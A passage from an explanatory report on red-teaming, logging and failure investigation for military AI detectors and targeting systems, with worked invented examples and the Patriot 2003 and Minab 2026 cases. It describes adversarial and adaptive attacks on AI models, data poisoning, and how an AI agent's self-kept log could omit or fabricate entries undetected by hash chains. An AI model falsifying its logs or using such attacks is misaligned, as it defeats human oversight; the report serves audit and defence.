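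GARD left open how well attacks on AI models would work in the field. Researchers had mostly demonstrated them in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model, and DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) acknowledges that the results may not reflect real operations. The attacks might be less effective in dust and bad light, or more effective when an enemy combines them with jamming. DARPA's successor programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), uses a red team to test this by attacking working systems. It covers models that recognise and classify things, but not language models.

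SABER's plan has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. This improves on ordinary red-teaming, which Ligo and colleagues describe as typically a single event that does not allow statistical analysis. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle, and the main measure is average speed. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail reconnaissance or strike missions. The drone's AI is supposed to finish the mission when jamming cuts off its operator, so it cannot hand control to a person as a safeguard.

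Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the programme manager's presentation to bidders, scores the red team as follows:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the normalised time and cost of producing the attack, and the three weights add up to 1. The red team is supposed to raise R by 20% between the first and third experiments, with a goal of 40% by the fourth.

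R depends on how quick and cheap an attack is as well as how much damage it does, so it is easy to misread as a measure of the vehicle. Suppose a vehicle slows from 20 kilometres an hour to 10 under attack, so P is 0.5. With equal weights and with T and C both at 0.6, R is 1.76. If the team learns to do the same damage with T and C at 0.4, R rises by 31% to 2.31, although the vehicle is no slower than before. It is useful to know that an attack has become quicker and cheaper, but a programme office deciding whether to field the vehicle would need P, T and C separately.

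SABER was still running in 2026. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract under the program that February, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). By early December DARPA appeared to have published no results, and its *SABER* page still described the security risks of battlefield AI in operation as "largely unknown".

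### Enemies who know the defence

Some researchers doubt that tests against known attacks prove much, because a real attacker studies the defence and then designs an attack to beat it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) called such attacks adaptive and argued that every proposed defence needs to be tested against one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) developed tailored attacks on thirteen published defences to check whether the original tests had been strong enough. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reported that, in tests of Google's Gemini 2.0 language model, adaptive attacks did at least as well as fixed ones in 16 of 24 cases.

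This objection has much less force against tests of natural disruption, because fog does not adapt to the detector. Such tests clearly rank designs. Van Woerden and colleagues compared two models of similar size that were equally accurate on clean pictures, at 34.8%. In snow, one had a robustness score of 60.0% and the other 38.2%, a difference that tests on clean pictures would not have revealed. Testing also identifies conditions in which a detector should not be used. A commander who knows that it fails at dusk can send a patrol or a thermal camera instead. It is also better to find this weakness before an enemy does, because the enemy could exploit it by moving at dusk.

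The objection is largely right about what a good score proves against deliberate attacks. Recall under the strongest attack that testers tried is only an upper limit on recall under the strongest attack possible. The ranking of two designs can also reverse under a stronger attack, if the one that scored better relied on the attacker not knowing how it worked. Red teams can reduce this risk by studying the defence before they attack it, and by counting results case by case, as the 2018 paper recommended. For example, two attacks might each leave the invented detector finding 80 of 100 trucks. If they hide different trucks, an enemy who can choose the better attack for each truck leaves it finding only 60, which is the figure the commander needs.

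A bad score is firmer evidence than a good one, because one successful attack is enough to show a weakness. The contract for the invented detector could require that the red team have full knowledge of the defence and a stated number of weeks to beat it. The programme would have to repeat the test whenever somebody published a stronger attack, even if the detector had not changed.

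## What must be recorded to make data flows transparent?

Test results, including those from a red team, are of little use after a failure unless records show which version of the system was running. Engineers need a history of how developers built the model and a log of what the system did with each input while in use.

### Before the system goes into use

The history starts with the training data. The Department of Defense guidebook lists what a data card should contain: the source of the data, ideally with a contact; the date and purpose of collection; sample images and labels; every change developers made to the data, including any synthetic data; and known limits. Even a short entry can be useful. If the card for the invented detector reads "twelve flights over desert tracks, June and July", a tester can see before running anything that the model wasn't trained on paved roads.

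Labels need their own records. If the hypothetical detector's labellers were told to skip vehicles under camouflage nets, the model would learn to ignore those vehicles, and only the labelling instructions would show that this resulted from someone's decision. It also helps to record who drew, checked and later corrected each bounding box.

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, advises logging changes to data in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. Whoever revises the data signs the revision. If developers permanently crop or flip an image, they record the altered copy as a new entry and describe the change. The ledger is most useful after a poisoning attack. If one supplier's images turn out to be corrupt, engineers can use the ledger to identify them and, if they also logged which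 data each model used, find the affected models.

Developers should also keep the training settings, such as how far the weights move at each step and how many times the model goes through the data. The Department of Defense manual warns that several training runs on the same data can produce different models, so these settings don't identify the finished model. The version history therefore needs a hash of the weights file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if even a single bit of the file changes. The history should link each hash to the tests passed by that version and the dates it was in service.

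A model card can omit settings that affect what a system shows its user. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the standards agency NIST, offers voluntary templates for documenting datasets and models. It defines a model as its architecture and parameters, and leaves whole systems to future work because practices for documenting them are less mature. In the invented system, the score cut-off and the software that merges overlapping boxes fall outside that definition. Two systems with identical model cards could therefore show an analyst different boxes, so the programme has to document these settings separately.

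American purchasing rules require little of this in detail. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an imaginary targeting system through the Pentagon's process for buying software and compared it with a conventional flight planner. They rated the guidance on data governance and data rights only "partial" because it directs programmes to protect their data and plan for rights but sets no specific requirements for provenance, labelling quality or delivering data in a form suited to retraining. Their list of principal documents does not include the operational testing manual, which requires data cards and version histories, so the gap is somewhat narrower than the rating suggests, although the manual also sets no minimum for labelling quality.

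### One mark, field by field

Military video metadata can already hold some of the information that a decision record needs. ImpleoTV's *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags* lists the fields that its software reads from a US standard for targets detected in video. They include the time, frame number, sensor, corners of the box and confidence level. Two other fields give the number of targets detected in the frame and the number reported. If nine targets were detected and four were reported, a reader can tell that five were left out, but not where they were.

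The record below is for a single mark by the invented detector, and all its values are invented.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | Flight 31, frame 412,907, box 2 | Which mark is this? |
| Frame time | 09:49:23.57, camera clock | When did the camera take the picture? |
| Aircraft position | Coordinates measured at 09:49:23.10 | Where was the drone, and how old was that reading? |
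| Picture | Hash of the 640-pixel frame; link lost 3% of data | What did the model receive, and was it damaged? |
| Model | Version 4.2; hash of weights | Which test results apply? |
| Settings | Cut-off 0.50; merging rule | Which candidates would the software drop? |
| Output | "Vehicle", 10 by 5 pixels, score 0.71 | What did the model mark? |
| Other candidates | Nine found, four shown; boxes and scores of the other five | Did the model nearly mark something else? |
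| Display | Box appeared at 09:49:24.9; score hidden | What could the analyst see? |
| Analyst | Account 17 accepted at 09:49:27.3; no reason entered | Which account accepted it, and how quickly? |
| Message | Coordinates sent at 09:49:28.0 | What did the targeting cell receive? |
| Security level | Secret; two allies may read it | Who may see this record? |
| Chain | Hash of the previous entry | Has anyone altered the log? |

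An investigator could learn from this invented record that the position reading was 0.47 seconds older than the picture. At 50 metres a second, that puts the drone about 24 metres from where the software placed it. The record also shows that the analyst accepted the box after 2.4 seconds without seeing its score. An engineer could use the stored frame, weights and settings to rerun the model and check that the same box appears.

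The record does not show why the model gave that patch of ground a score of 0.71, and an engineer would have to experiment on the stored frame to find out. It also does not show whether a vehicle was there. A score of 0.71 means a 71% chance of a vehicle only if tests have found that marks with that score are right about 71% of the time. The analyst's entry shows that somebody using account 17 pressed a button, but not what that person looked at or understood.

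The screen may not show exactly what the model produced, and engineers who assume that it does can easily leave out the display field. In a video viewer made by Haivision, for example, a target stays on the target list while the stream remains connected, even after it has left the picture. Someone reading a log of only the model's outputs could then conclude that the analyst's screen listed no vehicle when it still did.

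A record of human approval can also mislead about what the analyst approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) considers a firm that claims a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. A click in the agent's own chat window is weak evidence for this claim, and an approval that names the recipient and the attachment and is held on a separate server would be better. In the hypothetical system, the analyst accepts a box on a picture before software turns the box into map coordinates, so the analyst never approves the location. If the terrain map was wrong, the cell could receive a point one street away from the truck, with a record of human approval attached. Showing the analyst the coordinates before acceptance, and storing them with the acceptance, would close this gap.

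A missed truck leaves no trace unless the system writes a record for every frame, including those in which it marked nothing. An investigator who knows roughly when the truck passed could then find the frame and check whether the model gave the truck a score that was too low for it to be marked.

Civilian law provides little guidance on which fields to record. According to Zhao, the European duty to log events will apply to the first group of high-risk systems from December 2027, but the law doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

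### What a hash chain proves

People may want to change a log after an accident. To make changes visible, software can link the entries in a chain, in which each entry's hash covers both the new record and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means "joined to", and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 32 bytes. If somebody changes "accepted" to "rejected" in record 500 of the invented log, the stored hash of record 500 no longer matches its contents. If the forger recalculates that hash, the stored hash of record 501 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

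Chaining records takes little computing time. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) measured a processing time of tens of microseconds per event for a chained log of AI-assisted work. At 50 microseconds each, a day's 864,000 records would take 43 seconds. The software flagged every change in 2,000 randomised trials, though Nakrani acknowledges that this follows from the way the chain works.

Because hashing takes so little computation, a forger who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain from record 500 onwards in less than a minute. The usual defence is a checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash that somebody else holds and that a rebuilt chain will not match. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, aimed to protect events logged before an attacker takes over the logging machine. After the takeover, the machine can write false entries with valid hashes.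 They also arranged the hashes in a tree so that an auditor can check one entry without reading the entire log. For 864,000 records, this check takes about 20 hashes.

A chained log can also pass verification when its last entries are missing. *PerceptFence*, which controls what an AI assistant can see of a shared screen, keeps a chained log of its decisions. *PerceptFence* (2026) reports that its checking function detects edited or reordered entries but accepts a log that is empty or has been cut short. Checkpoints that include the number of entries would reveal most cases of missing entries.

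None of these measures ensures that a record is accurate. If the camera's clock is half a second slow, the chain will preserve the wrong time.

A valid hash chain also does not prove that the log is complete. Zhao's proof compares two possible histories. In one, the system obeyed the rule and logged everything it did. In the other, it also took an action that broke the rule and did not log it. Both histories produce the same log, so no check of that log alone can distinguish them. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log an AI agent's software kept of its own activity. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The experiment comes from one small preprint, but its result for omissions is what the proof predicts.

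The remedy is a second log that the first system can't write to. In the invented example, the targeting cell could keep its own list of messages received. A message with no matching decision record would mean that the ground station's log has a gap, and a message that the station logged but the cell never received would mean that it was lost on the way. This comparison can't cover marks that the analyst rejected, because they never left the station, but checking the log against the camera's own frame count helps. If the camera took 864,000 frames and the log holds 863,100 records, then 30 seconds are missing, and somebody has to find out whether the radio link or the log lost them.

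### Eight hours of video and a narrow link

Suppose the hypothetical ground station receives video at 30 frames a second and 5 megabits a second, writes a 2-kilobyte record for each frame, and has a 64-kilobit-per-second link to headquarters. In eight hours it receives 8 × 3,600 × 30 = 864,000 frames, and the link can carry 64,000 × 28,800 / 8 bytes, or about 0.23 gigabytes.

| What the station might send | Size for eight hours | Compared with the link's capacity |
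|---|---|---|
| Exact 640 × 360 frames, as the model received them | 597 GB | About 2,600 times |
| Compressed video | 18 GB | 78 times |
| A record for every frame | 1.7 GB | 7.5 times |
| A hash of every record | 0.028 GB | 12% |
| The latest chain hash, once a second | 0.0009 GB | 0.4% |

The main limit is the link, not storage, since one ordinary disk at the station could hold several weeks of compressed video and records. Sending one day's records over the link would take 60 hours, and sending the video would take 26 days. Compression might shrink the records enough to fit, but they would then take capacity from orders and reports sent over the same link.

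Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what to send, what to keep at the station and what to delete. Sending the latest hash once a second is an easy choice because it uses almost no bandwidth and gives headquarters a checkpoint, so nobody at the station could rewrite the day's log without detection.

Pictures are harder to send. A ten-second clip at full quality takes 13 minutes, so the link could carry at most 36 in a shift. If headquarters received only clips of accepted marks, it would see only vehicles that the detector had found, so it also needs randomly chosen frames to learn about misses. If a single compressed frame takes 100 kilobytes, sending one every five minutes would use about 4% of the link. The resulting 96 frames a day are far too few to measure recall, but headquarters might notice from them that the landscape or the light had changed since the tests.

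The station also can't keep its exact frames for long, because they take up 597 gigabytes a shift. It could instead store the compressed video as it arrived, including any gaps, along with the version of the decoding software. An engineer could then rebuild the frames and use the stored hashes to check that they match what the model received.

### Secrets, allies and captured logs

Civilian companies also have to deal with storage and forgery, but in armed forces many of the people who need a record may not be allowed to read it. NSA advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. If the invented drone's video is secret, a mark on it is secret too, and the decision record probably is as well. A contractor's engineer without clearance couldn't open that record. The programme could release a reduced version with the model version, settings and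 score but no picture or place. Engineers could use it to count failures of a known type, but could rarely diagnose a new one from it.

The parts of one record may also sit on separate networks, with the video on one, the analyst's actions on another and the targeting cell's messages on a third. An investigator can join them only if the mark's number is kept whenever data moves between networks. Standards for military video already allow for this separation. According to Geospatial Intelligence Forum's *Standards for Motion*, metadata must state the imagery's security level. ImpleoTV describes a minimum set of metadata that is meant, among other things, to help video pass between security domains. Decision records need a similar agreed minimum set of metadata.

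Allies also set conditions on the data they share. Suppose a partner supplies video to the hypothetical system on condition that every copy is deleted after the operation. This conflicts with a log that nobody may rewrite. NSA recognises that owners of such databases may need to delete old material, though it is referring to data that is no longer relevant. One solution is to put only the video's hash in the chain and keep the encrypted video elsewhere. Destroying the key makes the video unreadable, but the chain can still be verified. Investigators could then no longer rerun the model on the video, so the allies should agree before the operation how long investigators may need it.

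A captured log could be more useful to an enemy than a captured drone. The invented log contains the cut-off and the scores of rejected candidates, which together would show an enemy how to hide a truck. A hash chain doesn't conceal this information. The station could encrypt each record with a public key and leave the matching private key at headquarters. Captors then couldn't read the stored records, but neither could the station's own technicians when something went wrong. Wiping the disk before capture protects the secrets but destroys every record that the station hasn't sent.

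Documents produced before deployment carry a similar risk. Amironesei and Dunietz note that evaluation results that help a buyer judge a model can also help an attacker. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that even a public request for proposals can reveal what the military's AI cannot yet do. It suggests keeping public requests general and giving the details in closed meetings or classified requests.

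### When the vendor keeps the model and the data

A decision record that names the model version used is much less useful if the vendor holds the only copy of that version. Programmes have to negotiate access to vendor-held models and the data used to develop them.

The best public evidence on how these negotiations go is *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It examined 13 AI purchases in depth, four of them at the Pentagon. Officials at all five agencies reviewed said they struggled to establish data and intellectual property rights, and to work out how to test AI before and after awarding a contract.

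Project Maven is the case closest to the invented detector. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities quickly. They later found they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliveries, and began adding performance metrics and requirements before awarding follow-on contracts. Maven's staff also held a two-day meeting on data rights with lawyers and contracting officials, but afterwards still wanted more training on intellectual property clauses for AI.

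The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had problems that a military coalition could also face. It used a model to assess damage from storms and other disasters in aerial images, but could not share the outputs with federal and state partners because it had not obtained the necessary rights at the start. To save time, FEMA used an existing contract for a separate planning tool, but that contract did not let it require the vendor to test the tool after the award. FEMA's staff also noticed that the damage model did not reliably distinguish between types of dwelling. They told the vendor but didn't document the problem, so other offices using the same contract might not have learned of it.

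GAO chose varied cases and does not treat them as representative. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with officials, although GAO also analysed 44 contracts and agreements. The review therefore shows that these problems occur, but not how often. They are probably not rare, since officials at all five agencies described them. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation that it require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, including useful contract clauses, and share them with other agencies.

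Most of the contracts that GAO examined in depth were for services, which also make it harder to record which model was used. If a vendor hosts the model, it may be able to replace the model without changing the name, and the buyer has no weights to hash. The buyer must then rely on the vendor for the version entered in the decision record. A buyer of the hypothetical detector could run the same 200 stored frames through the service every morning and log the results. Different results would show that something had changed, but some changes might not affect the results for those frames.

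Full access to a vendor's model and data may be expensive, and some vendors will refuse to sell it. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests asking for bids with different levels of access, so a programme can compare the price of each level with the testing it would save. A cheaper contract term might require the vendor to keep every fielded version for a set period, such as five years, and rerun it on request. The buyer would still depend on the vendor's honesty, but someone could at least reproduce the result.

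## How is a failure traced to its cause?

With good records and a stored copy of the model, investigators can rerun a failure and change parts of it until the error disappears. Suppose a newer version of the invented detector also names the type of vehicle. It marks a bus as an armoured vehicle, and the analyst accepts the mark, which then goes to the targeting cell. Before anyone acts on it, a second drone films passengers getting off the bus. The investigators suspect an out-of-date map layer, a picture damaged by compression, a model error or a rushed review.

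### From the records to a replay

The most urgent task is to preserve the evidence. In the invented case, the drone's memory still holds the exact frames, but the next flight will overwrite them, and a routine update may replace the map layer overnight. Investigators copy the frames and the map layer, along with the weights, settings and decoding software. They also interview the analyst before running any tests, because knowing the results tends to change how people remember events.

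Investigators next build a timeline, which requires comparing clocks. If the ground station logged sending its message at 14:06:31.0 and the cell logged receiving it at 14:06:30.2, the clocks differ by at least 0.8 seconds, since a message can't be received before it is sent. The corrected timeline shows that the analyst accepted the mark after 2.1 seconds, with 46 others waiting. The timeline should also cover events well before the flight, which in this case show that the "army depot" on the map closed two years ago and became a bus station.

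Investigators first replay the case with the original frames, map, settings and model version. If the replay gives the original score of 0.62, they can trust the setup. Otherwise, something is missing from the record. Many video systems track objects from frame to frame, so the replay has to start some seconds before the mark.

Then the investigators swap in a current map, a clean picture from the drone's memory, or both. In this invented system, the software adds 0.15 to the "armoured vehicle" score for anything inside a listed military site, and it shows the mark if the total is at least 0.50.

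| Map layer | Picture | Score | Marked as armoured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Compressed | 0.62 | Yes |
| Current | Compressed | 0.47 | No |
| Old | Clean | 0.45 | No |
| Current | Clean | 0.30 | No |

The old map and the compression were both causes, because correcting either one alone would have prevented the mark. There is no sensible way to divide the blame between them into percentages that add up to 100.

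Changing one factor at a time can also mislead. Suppose every score in the table were 0.08 higher. Correcting only the map would give 0.55 and correcting only the picture 0.53. Both scores are above the cut-off, so an investigator might wrongly rule out both as causes. Only correcting both would bring the score below the cut-off, to 0.38. Trying every combination is worthwhile because three software factors with two settings each need just eight runs.

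The model classifies the clean picture correctly, but it may still be at fault, because it receives compressed pictures in service and people can still recognise the bus in this one. Engineers could therefore test it on compressed pictures of 200 other buses. If the hypothetical model classifies 31 of them as armoured, compared with 2 when the same 200 pictures are clean, it has a general weakness that tests on clean pictures missed.

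Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that a lack of explainability makes failures harder to diagnose. Replay can still locate the fault without anyone understanding the weights, but it doesn't explain why a compressed image of a bus resembles an armoured vehicle. To investigate that, engineers might blur only the windows in a clean image of the bus and see whether the armoured-vehicle score rises.

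Investigators cannot rerun the decision with the same analyst, who now knows about the bus. They can instead hide the same mark among ordinary ones and show it to other analysts. Suppose 14 out of 20 accept it when they have three seconds, and 5 out of 20 accept it when they have twenty. A gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred such experiments, so haste probably contributed. But five analysts accepted the mark even with twenty seconds, so more time would not fully solve the problem.

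In this invented case, all four suspected causes contributed. A finding of "analyst error" would be true, but the system would still show the next analyst the same wrong mark. Each cause needs its own fix. The map layer could carry an expiry date, and the queue could have a limit. The drone could send an uncompressed crop of anything the detector is about to label as armoured. A crop of 100 by 100 pixels takes 30 kilobytes, which the video link can carry in about a twentieth of a second.

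Developers would also retrain the model on compressed images of buses. They would add the original frame to the regression tests, along with compressed images of other buses that were kept out of training, because the model may have memorised the original frame.

### Where replay stops working

Some software gives different outputs for identical inputs. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then changes the total slightly, which matters when a score is very close to the cut-off. Language models usually pick each word partly at random.

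Suppose investigators rerun the invented bus frame 100 times and get "armoured vehicle" 30 times. The true rate is then probably between 22% and 40%, so the error was not a rare accident. But unless the system stored its random numbers, they can't tell what caused the error in the original run. If using a current map reduces the count to 10, they can say that the old map raised the risk, but not that a current map would have prevented the error that day. Even if none of the 100 reruns reproduces the error, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%.

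A failure is harder to trace if the vendor has updated the model and deleted the old version. If the new version labels the bus correctly, the update may have fixed the weakness, or it may have shifted the scores just enough to change the result for this frame. Investigators can still establish that the map was out of date and the review was quick, but they can't measure how much either the map or the compression affected the old model's score.

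Replay is also weaker when a system's outputs affect its later inputs. If the hypothetical detector steered the camera, a different output would have pointed the camera elsewhere, and there would be no recording of that view. A self-driving vehicle has this problem whenever it steers. Investigators need a simulation to work out what would have happened next, so their conclusion depends on how accurate the simulation is.

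### Looking for failures in advance

Engineers can do some of this work before anything goes wrong. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list each part of a system, how it can fail and what would happen if it did. They often rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings to decide what to fix first. The ratings below are invented.

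| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map layer out of date | 9 | 4 | 8 | 288 |
| Clocks disagree | 7 | 3 | 6 | 126 |
| Video link drops out | 5 | 8 | 2 | 80 |

The list of possible failures is more useful than the product of their scores. A severity of 8 isn't measurably twice as bad as a 4, and a rare catastrophe (10 × 2 × 2) gets the same product as a fairly common nuisance (2 × 4 × 5). The method also fits learned models awkwardly, because "mislabels a vehicle" is easy to write down but nobody can list in advance all the pictures that will cause it.

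Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines parts one by one, so it can miss accidents in which every part works as specified. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for these. Engineers name the losses they want to avoid, then diagram who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, they ask whether omitting it, taking it, taking it at the wrong time, or stopping it too soon or too late could be unsafe. They then work out how a controller could make that mistake, for example because its model of the situation is wrong.

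In the invented system, one such action is accepting a mark on a civilian vehicle. Suppose the display also outlines military sites, and an analyst treats the outline around a mark as independent evidence for it. The detector has already added 0.15 to the score because the mark is inside that outline, so one old map entry counts twice. This happens even though the map office updated the layer on schedule, the software followed its specification and the analyst followed the training. Hiding the outline until the analyst has judged the picture would remove the double counting.

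The Department of Defense includes STPA among the test-planning methods in its guidebook on autonomous systems. The guidebook excludes decision aids that do not act physically, such as the invented detector, but nothing in STPA requires that exclusion. STPA's main weakness is its dependence on the diagram. Analysts will miss the double counting if they don't draw the arrow from the map to the score. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely an accident is.

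### The assurance case

These analyses and test results can serve as evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a claim about a system is true. Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom work at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, propose the same top-level claim for every AI system. The claim is that, within its defined scope, the system achieves its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Risk here combines the severity of a harmful event with its probability.

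For the hypothetical detector, a narrower claim might be that the system sends fewer than 1 in 400 buses to the targeting cell as armoured vehicles. The argument could rest on tests on withheld video showing that the detector mislabels 1 bus in 50, and trials with planted false marks showing that analysts wrongly accept 1 in 10. Multiplying these rates gives 1 in 500.

That multiplication assumes the two errors are independent. If the pictures that fool the detector also tend to fool people, analysts might accept half of the detector's mistakes, and the rate would be 1 in 100. The claim could therefore be false even if both test results were correct. A reviewer can notice this more easily when the argument is written out than when the two results are in separate reports.

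Kapusta and colleagues describe how separate reviews can miss a problem in this way. A safety board might approve a robot's mechanics while a security team tests its ordinary software, and neither might check whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously. Their framework would combine existing safety, security and ethics documents into one argument and make approval depend on continued monitoring and retesting.

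An assurance case is also useful after a failure. If the failure contradicts a claim in the case, engineers can look up everything else that relied on that claim. A team writing the case for its own product may collect only supporting evidence, so someone outside the team should be paid to attack the argument, as a red team attacks the model.

### Patriot, 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot was an older, rule-based system whose computer identified hostile missiles by criteria that people had programmed. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and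 American witnesses.

The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The object was the Tornado, which had just begun its descent. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The board identified eight contributory factors.

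| Factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | Covered anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so were much too broad for the known Iraqi threat |
| Rules of engagement | Not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft classified as a missile |
| Doctrine and training | Taught crews to fire early and trust the system, with little on false alarms |
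| Battery working alone | Its communications equipment was still on the way from the US, so the crew lacked the wider air picture |
| Battery's IFF | Encrypted challenges worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used |
| Tornado's IFF | Had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the crew didn't know about |
| Routes and airspace control | Procedures did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were |
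| Instructions to aircrew | Misleading about flying without IFF |

Several of these are interface failures. The radar screen showed a classification that the crew had no data link to check. The Tornado's cockpit gave no warning of certain power failures. A procedure existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the Tornado's crew could use it only if they knew about the fault.

The board also found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF challenge during the mission. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault, but this could mean either that the Tornado had passed the check or that the unit had not checked it. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete a challenge and response after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure.

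The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor because they made the accident more likely. It did not claim that loading the codes would have saved the aircraft, and with a failed power supply it might not have. Investigators of AI failures will often have to settle for concluding that a factor made the failure more likely.

American investigators shared evidence openly with the British but emphasised a different cause. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. This account comes from a press release, which may omit other factors. In Britain, the junior defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The longer British list of causes is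 more useful because it gives more people something to fix. If only the transponder had been repaired, the battery could still have mistaken another aircraft with a faulty transponder for a missile.

SpaceWar's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004) recounts that Patriots shot down a second friendly aircraft, a US Navy F-18, on 2 April, killing its pilot. Whatever its causes, the second shootdown happened 11 days after the first and more than a year before the British published their findings. Investigators who find a plausible danger should therefore warn other units without waiting for proof.

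The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later credited Patriot with destroying eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth, and suggested that there had been too many batteries, according to MIT Technology Review. American and allied forces had deployed 62 batteries. With so few real targets, even a low rate of misidentification could do great harm.

Engineers could read Patriot's criteria, unlike the weights of a vision model. The accident still happened, because the criteria were wrong for the war in which the crew used them.

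### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a US strike on a primary school in Minab killed at least 156 people, most of them children, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the error occurred when people chose or checked the target, not because a missile went astray.

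American forces used the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven, in the campaign. Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications, and proposed ways to strike targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. No official body appears to have published a finding on what part AI played at Minab. Lawmakers demanded in July that the Pentagon release its findings, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and seem to have remained so as of early December.

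The public therefore knows about the inquiry only from press reports, which rely mostly on unnamed officials. The reports agree most on the role of outdated data. The school had once been inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard but was walled off between 2013 and 2016, according to an analysis of satellite images that Air Force Times cited. Just Security summarised reports that a preliminary military inquiry had blamed outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. An analyst had noted the changes years earlier, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

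Accounts of Maven's role are less settled. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. According to Futurism, officials quoted by the New York Times called the strike human error regardless of how the military had selected the target. These accounts are compatible because, as with the invented bus, software can pass on an old record and a person can approve the result.

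Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, such as the old record in this case, but its supplier, Palantir, said it is responsible neither for the underlying data nor for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Both statements appear in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. If they are accurate, the software may have worked as Palantir intended while its users relied on a check that it did not perform. STPA is designed to find this kind of gap before an accident.

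To answer part of the question about AI, investigators could correct the site's entry, run the same version of Maven with the rest of that day's data unchanged, and see whether it still recommended the school. They would also need to know what the reviewers saw on their screens and how long they had. The Pentagon has not said publicly whether it kept the records needed for such a test. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used AI to identify the school as a target, and almost nine months later there was apparently still no public answer.

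## Do explanations help the people who use military AI?

In the invented bus case, the analyst accepted the detector's "armoured vehicle" label in 2.1 seconds, but investigators could later spend days on reruns to find out why the detector had mislabelled a bus. An on-screen explanation should give the analyst some of the investigators' insight in time to use it. To do that, it has to be faithful, meaning it matches what the model did, and it has to improve the analyst's decisions.

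An explanation may be faithful, meaning that it shows what the model relied on, without helping the user, and a convincing explanation may not be faithful. A heat map may correctly show that the model relied on a patch of road and still mean nothing to a busy analyst. A caption reading "six wheels and a turret" may persuade the analyst immediately, even though the model responded to a nearby fence. Engineers can test faithfulness with software alone, but they need experiments with people to find out whether explanations improve decisions.

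### How the main methods work

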